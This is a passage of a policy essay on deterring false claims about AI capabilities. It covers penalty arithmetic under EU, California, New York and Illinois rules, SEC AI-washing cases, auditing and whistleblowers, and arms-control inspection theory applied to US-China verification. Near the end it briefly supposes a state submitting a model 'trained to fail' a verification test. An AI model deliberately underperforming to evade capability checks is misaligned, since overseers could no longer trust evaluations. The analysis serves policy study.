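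The listener expected a claim of about 230,000, give or take 73,000, so 300,000 is high but not extreme. Subtracting the expected inflation leaves 220,000. Working in thousands, the weight on this corrected claim is 1,600/(1,600 + 3,600 + 100), or 0.30. The estimate is therefore 150 + 0.30 × 70, or about 171,000 chips, with a standard deviation of about 33,000.

A defence planner who wants a number with an 80% chance of being high enough, as in the missile-gap example, should prepare for about 199,000 chips, but the estimate stays at 171,000. If an inspection later counts 250,000, the listener records a gap of 50,000 and expects slightly less inflation in that government's next announcement.

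## Making false reports costly

A listener who discounts a claim takes the speaker's incentives as given. Governments can also change those incentives by punishing false reports.

### When a lie still pays

Lying benefits a speaker when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. The EU's AI Act is a good test because its fines are large. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer of general-purpose models that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

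Suppose the company would gain €200 million by understating what its model can do. Lying is profitable on average unless the chance of the maximum fine is at least 200/1,200, or about 17%. But the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and keep the fine proportionate, so the company may expect to pay much less.

| Gain from the lie | Chance of a fine needed to deter it, if the fine is €1.2 billion | If the fine is €120 million |
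|---|---|---|
| €20 million | 1.7% | 17% |
| €200 million | 17% | Even certainty is not enough |
| €1 billion | 83% | Even certainty is not enough |

If a liar who is caught also loses the gain, the 17% falls to 200/(200 + 1,200), or 14%. Mistakes by the regulator weaken the deterrent. If liars have a 15% chance of a fine and honest companies have a 5% chance, lying adds only 10 percentage points to the risk, so it raises the expected fine by €120 million rather than €180 million.

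### Which false claims the laws cover

The European rule punishes careless errors as well as deliberate ones, whether they make the developer's model look stronger or weaker. The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses to let it test the model. But the rule concerns information that developers give the Commission, so it doesn't cover a boast in a press release.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers more kinds of statement but fewer subjects. It forbids developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control. A developer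 that falsely called its model harmless would break this rule. On a plain reading, a developer that invented a dangerous ability for publicity would break it too. The rule usually wouldn't cover a false claim about programming skill or training costs.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. It would therefore not deter a developer from a single lie worth $2 million, even if punishment were certain, unless the developer also feared the publicity. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for each later one.

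| Law | Statements covered | Maximum penalty | Overstatement | Understatement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Information given to the Commission about general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes | Yes | Advertising and other public claims |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it | $1 million per violation | Only about catastrophic risk | Only about catastrophic risk | Ordinary performance, costs and chips |
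| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | Same | Same | Same |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act, with audits from 2028 | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million | Same | Same | Same |
| American securities law | Anything important to investors | Fines, repayment of gains and, for criminal fraud, prison | Yes, the usual target | Yes, if it misleads investors | Claims that mislead only regulators or rivals |

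The California and New York bans apply to every developer above the computing threshold, but their penalty clauses cover only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. None of these laws is much use against a government that lies about its own AI.

### What "AI washing" cases punish

Securities regulators have the most experience with false claims about AI. They use the term "AI washing" for exaggerating how much AI a product uses or what the AI can do. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. It found that Delphia did not have the AI it claimed to use to turn clients' data into investment decisions. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors, but did not fine it. Presto had claimed that its drive-through system removed the need for people to take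 orders, when people still had to help with most of them.

The threat of prison may deter people more than a fine. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did it by hand. A $225,000 fine like Delphia's would mean little to someone who hoped to raise that much.

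In each of these cases, the alleged lie was about something fairly easy to establish, such as whether the software existed or whether people were doing its job. A developer that tested 27 versions of a model and published only the best score would be harder to prosecute, because the score would be real. Securities law also forbids misleading half-truths, but a court would have to decide whether investors would have cared about the other 26 scores. Understatement could also mislead investors, for example into selling their shares too cheaply, but the best-known AI cases all concern exaggeration.

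### When penalties produce silence

Penalties can also discourage honest statements. Suppose a developer would gain €5 million in goodwill by publishing an honest estimate of its model's risks, but sees a 2% chance that a regulator will wrongly find it misleading. If a €1.2 billion fine applied to voluntary statements, the expected cost would be €24 million and the developer would say nothing. With a $1 million fine, the expected cost would be $20,000 and the developer would publish, but a fine that small wouldn't deter many liars.

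One solution is to reserve large fines for false answers to compulsory questions. The EU largely does this, and a developer that ignores the Commission's request for information risks the same fine as one that answers falsely.

California instead combines a ban on false statements with a duty to publish. When large developers release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A commenter on the forum essay *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does* argued that the ban does more good than harm only if developers have to disclose enough detail, and thought the law probably required it. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects honest mistakes but also gives liars a defence.

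Statements that are true but misleading are harder to prevent. "We found no evidence that the model can help make biological weapons" may be true only because the testers spent just an afternoon looking. California requires a summary of the results but doesn't prescribe details such as the number of attempts or the computing allowed. Requiring those figures would make evasive wording less useful. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what they publish. They must generally describe and justify each deletion and keep the full document for five years, so an investigator could later check what they left out.

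### Who would notice a lie

Raising the fine does little if nobody is likely to discover the lie. Several kinds of insider or outsider could help.

| Check | What it can see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor | Whether the developer follows the law and has adequate internal controls | The developer |
| Embedded evaluator | Unreleased models, failed tests and internal logs, if the developer allows it | Probably the developer, unless a government or charity does |
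| Whistleblower | Whatever the employee sees at work | The employee, who risks a career |
| White House accord | Internal controls, through an external auditor and a board committee | Probably the companies that signed it |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Illinois will require large developers to have one every year from 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer followed its own testing procedure without finding out whether a more thorough test would have given a higher score.

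The developer hires the auditor, who may want the job again next year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment can't depend on the result. These rules help, but evidence from India suggests going further. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the new source of payment may not explain the whole effect.

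DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposal for the US government to license and oversee the organisations that audit AI developers. This could make auditors less dependent on developers, although developers would still hire them.

An evaluator who works inside the company could notice things an annual auditor would miss, such as a test that staff quietly repeated until the score improved. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. How useful these evaluators are depends on whether they can publish bad news without permission. METR could not publish freely when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had to approve the post.

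Whistleblowers may know about a lie that no outsider would think to look for. SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to their managers, the state attorney general or a federal authority. A marketing employee who knows that a score is misleading would have to rely on more general employment law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protection, although developers often use outside testers. DLA Piper notes that the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. The SEC also gives whistleblowers a reason to take the risk, by paying them 10–30% of what it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. These rewards may also attract exaggerated complaints, so investigators still have to check them.

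The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds little direct deterrence because it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It could still deter false reports indirectly, because securities law might apply if a company told investors that it was following the accord when it wasn't.

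### Why honest states refuse inspectors

An attorney general can't fine a foreign government, so states that want to limit each other's weapons usually rely on monitoring and the threat of ending the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this approach often fails because an inspection that can reveal cheating can also reveal the inspected state's weaknesses.

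In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other rewards it for keeping the promise. The first state might start a secret weapons programme, which has a chance *s* of succeeding before the other side can respond. If it doesn't succeed, inspectors have a chance *d* of detecting it. Ignoring the effect of delay, the promise holds if:

[*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*] × reward ≥ *s* × gain from success − cost of the programme

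This is a version of the condition for a lie to be worthwhile. Suppose the reward is worth 20, success would be worth 100, the programme costs 5 and *s* is 20%. The right-hand side is 15, so inspectors need at least a 69% chance of detecting the programme. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

Inspections must also not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement. If they become that revealing once they have a 50% chance of detecting cheating, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides. Some level would always work if inspections revealed nothing except cheating.

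Britain faced this problem between the world wars. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might find that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level". Britain had promised to help protect France from Germany, and inspections would have shown France how little that promise was worth. Britain therefore resisted inspections to hide its weakness, not a secret buildup. The naval treaties avoided the problem because spies could watch shipyards from outside, although the spies missed smaller violations such as *Bismarck*'s extra weight.

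Coe and Vaynman explain Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors in a similar way. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. That finding seems too strong given what he told the FBI, but fear for his own safety explains why inspectors met the most resistance at his palaces and security offices.

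Refusing an inspection is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks, because honest states may refuse too. Suppose a cheating state would refuse 90% of the time and an honest one 60%. A listener who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the state was cheating should raise that estimate only to 60% after a refusal.

Better-designed inspections can ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban intermediate-range missiles, but "anytime, anywhere" inspections would have exposed other military secrets. American officials instead proposed a sensor at a missile factory that would detect banned missiles leaving it without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also decided that its military was resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the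 treaty in 1987.

Coe and Vaynman's three case studies cover arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The cases show that the problem arose in some very expensive races, but not that it caused all of that spending.

### Checking a declared AI capability

Suppose China declares that its best model can't carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. American inspectors could test the model, but they would also learn what it does well and where it fails, so China might refuse the test even if the declaration were true.

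The equivalent of the missile sensor would be a test that both governments designed. It would run on a computer that both had examined and show only whether the model exceeded an agreed limit. This could work fairly well for checking a boast, since China would want to submit its best model. It would work less well for checking a claim of weakness, because China could submit an inferior model or one trained to fail.

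Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. Training runs need many chips and a lot of power, so they are easier to observe than capabilities. But the monitors could also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power and which sites do secret work. Even brief reports that each run followed the rules could, over time, reveal how often a laboratory runs major experiments.

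Daley therefore wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other information and lets the inspected country check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a determined government. AI makes such leaks harder to prevent because it can extract more secrets from the same data. A country that fears this will offer less data, which leaves its rival less certain and likely to demand more.

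Monitors also need to discover a forbidden training run before someone copies the finished model. Models can gain new abilities without another large training run, for example by using more computing power on each answer, so an accurate declaration about training may still understate a country's capabilities.

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

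A government can send a false message through the incident channel as easily as a true one unless the other side can check it. A message that can't be checked may still be informative when both governments want to avoid the same disaster, such as mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. They have much less shared interest in telling the truth about how powerful their best secret models are.

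Daley recommends that technical experts test monitoring methods together before governments settle their negotiating positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but their work took two decades, and he thinks an AI version would have to move much faster.
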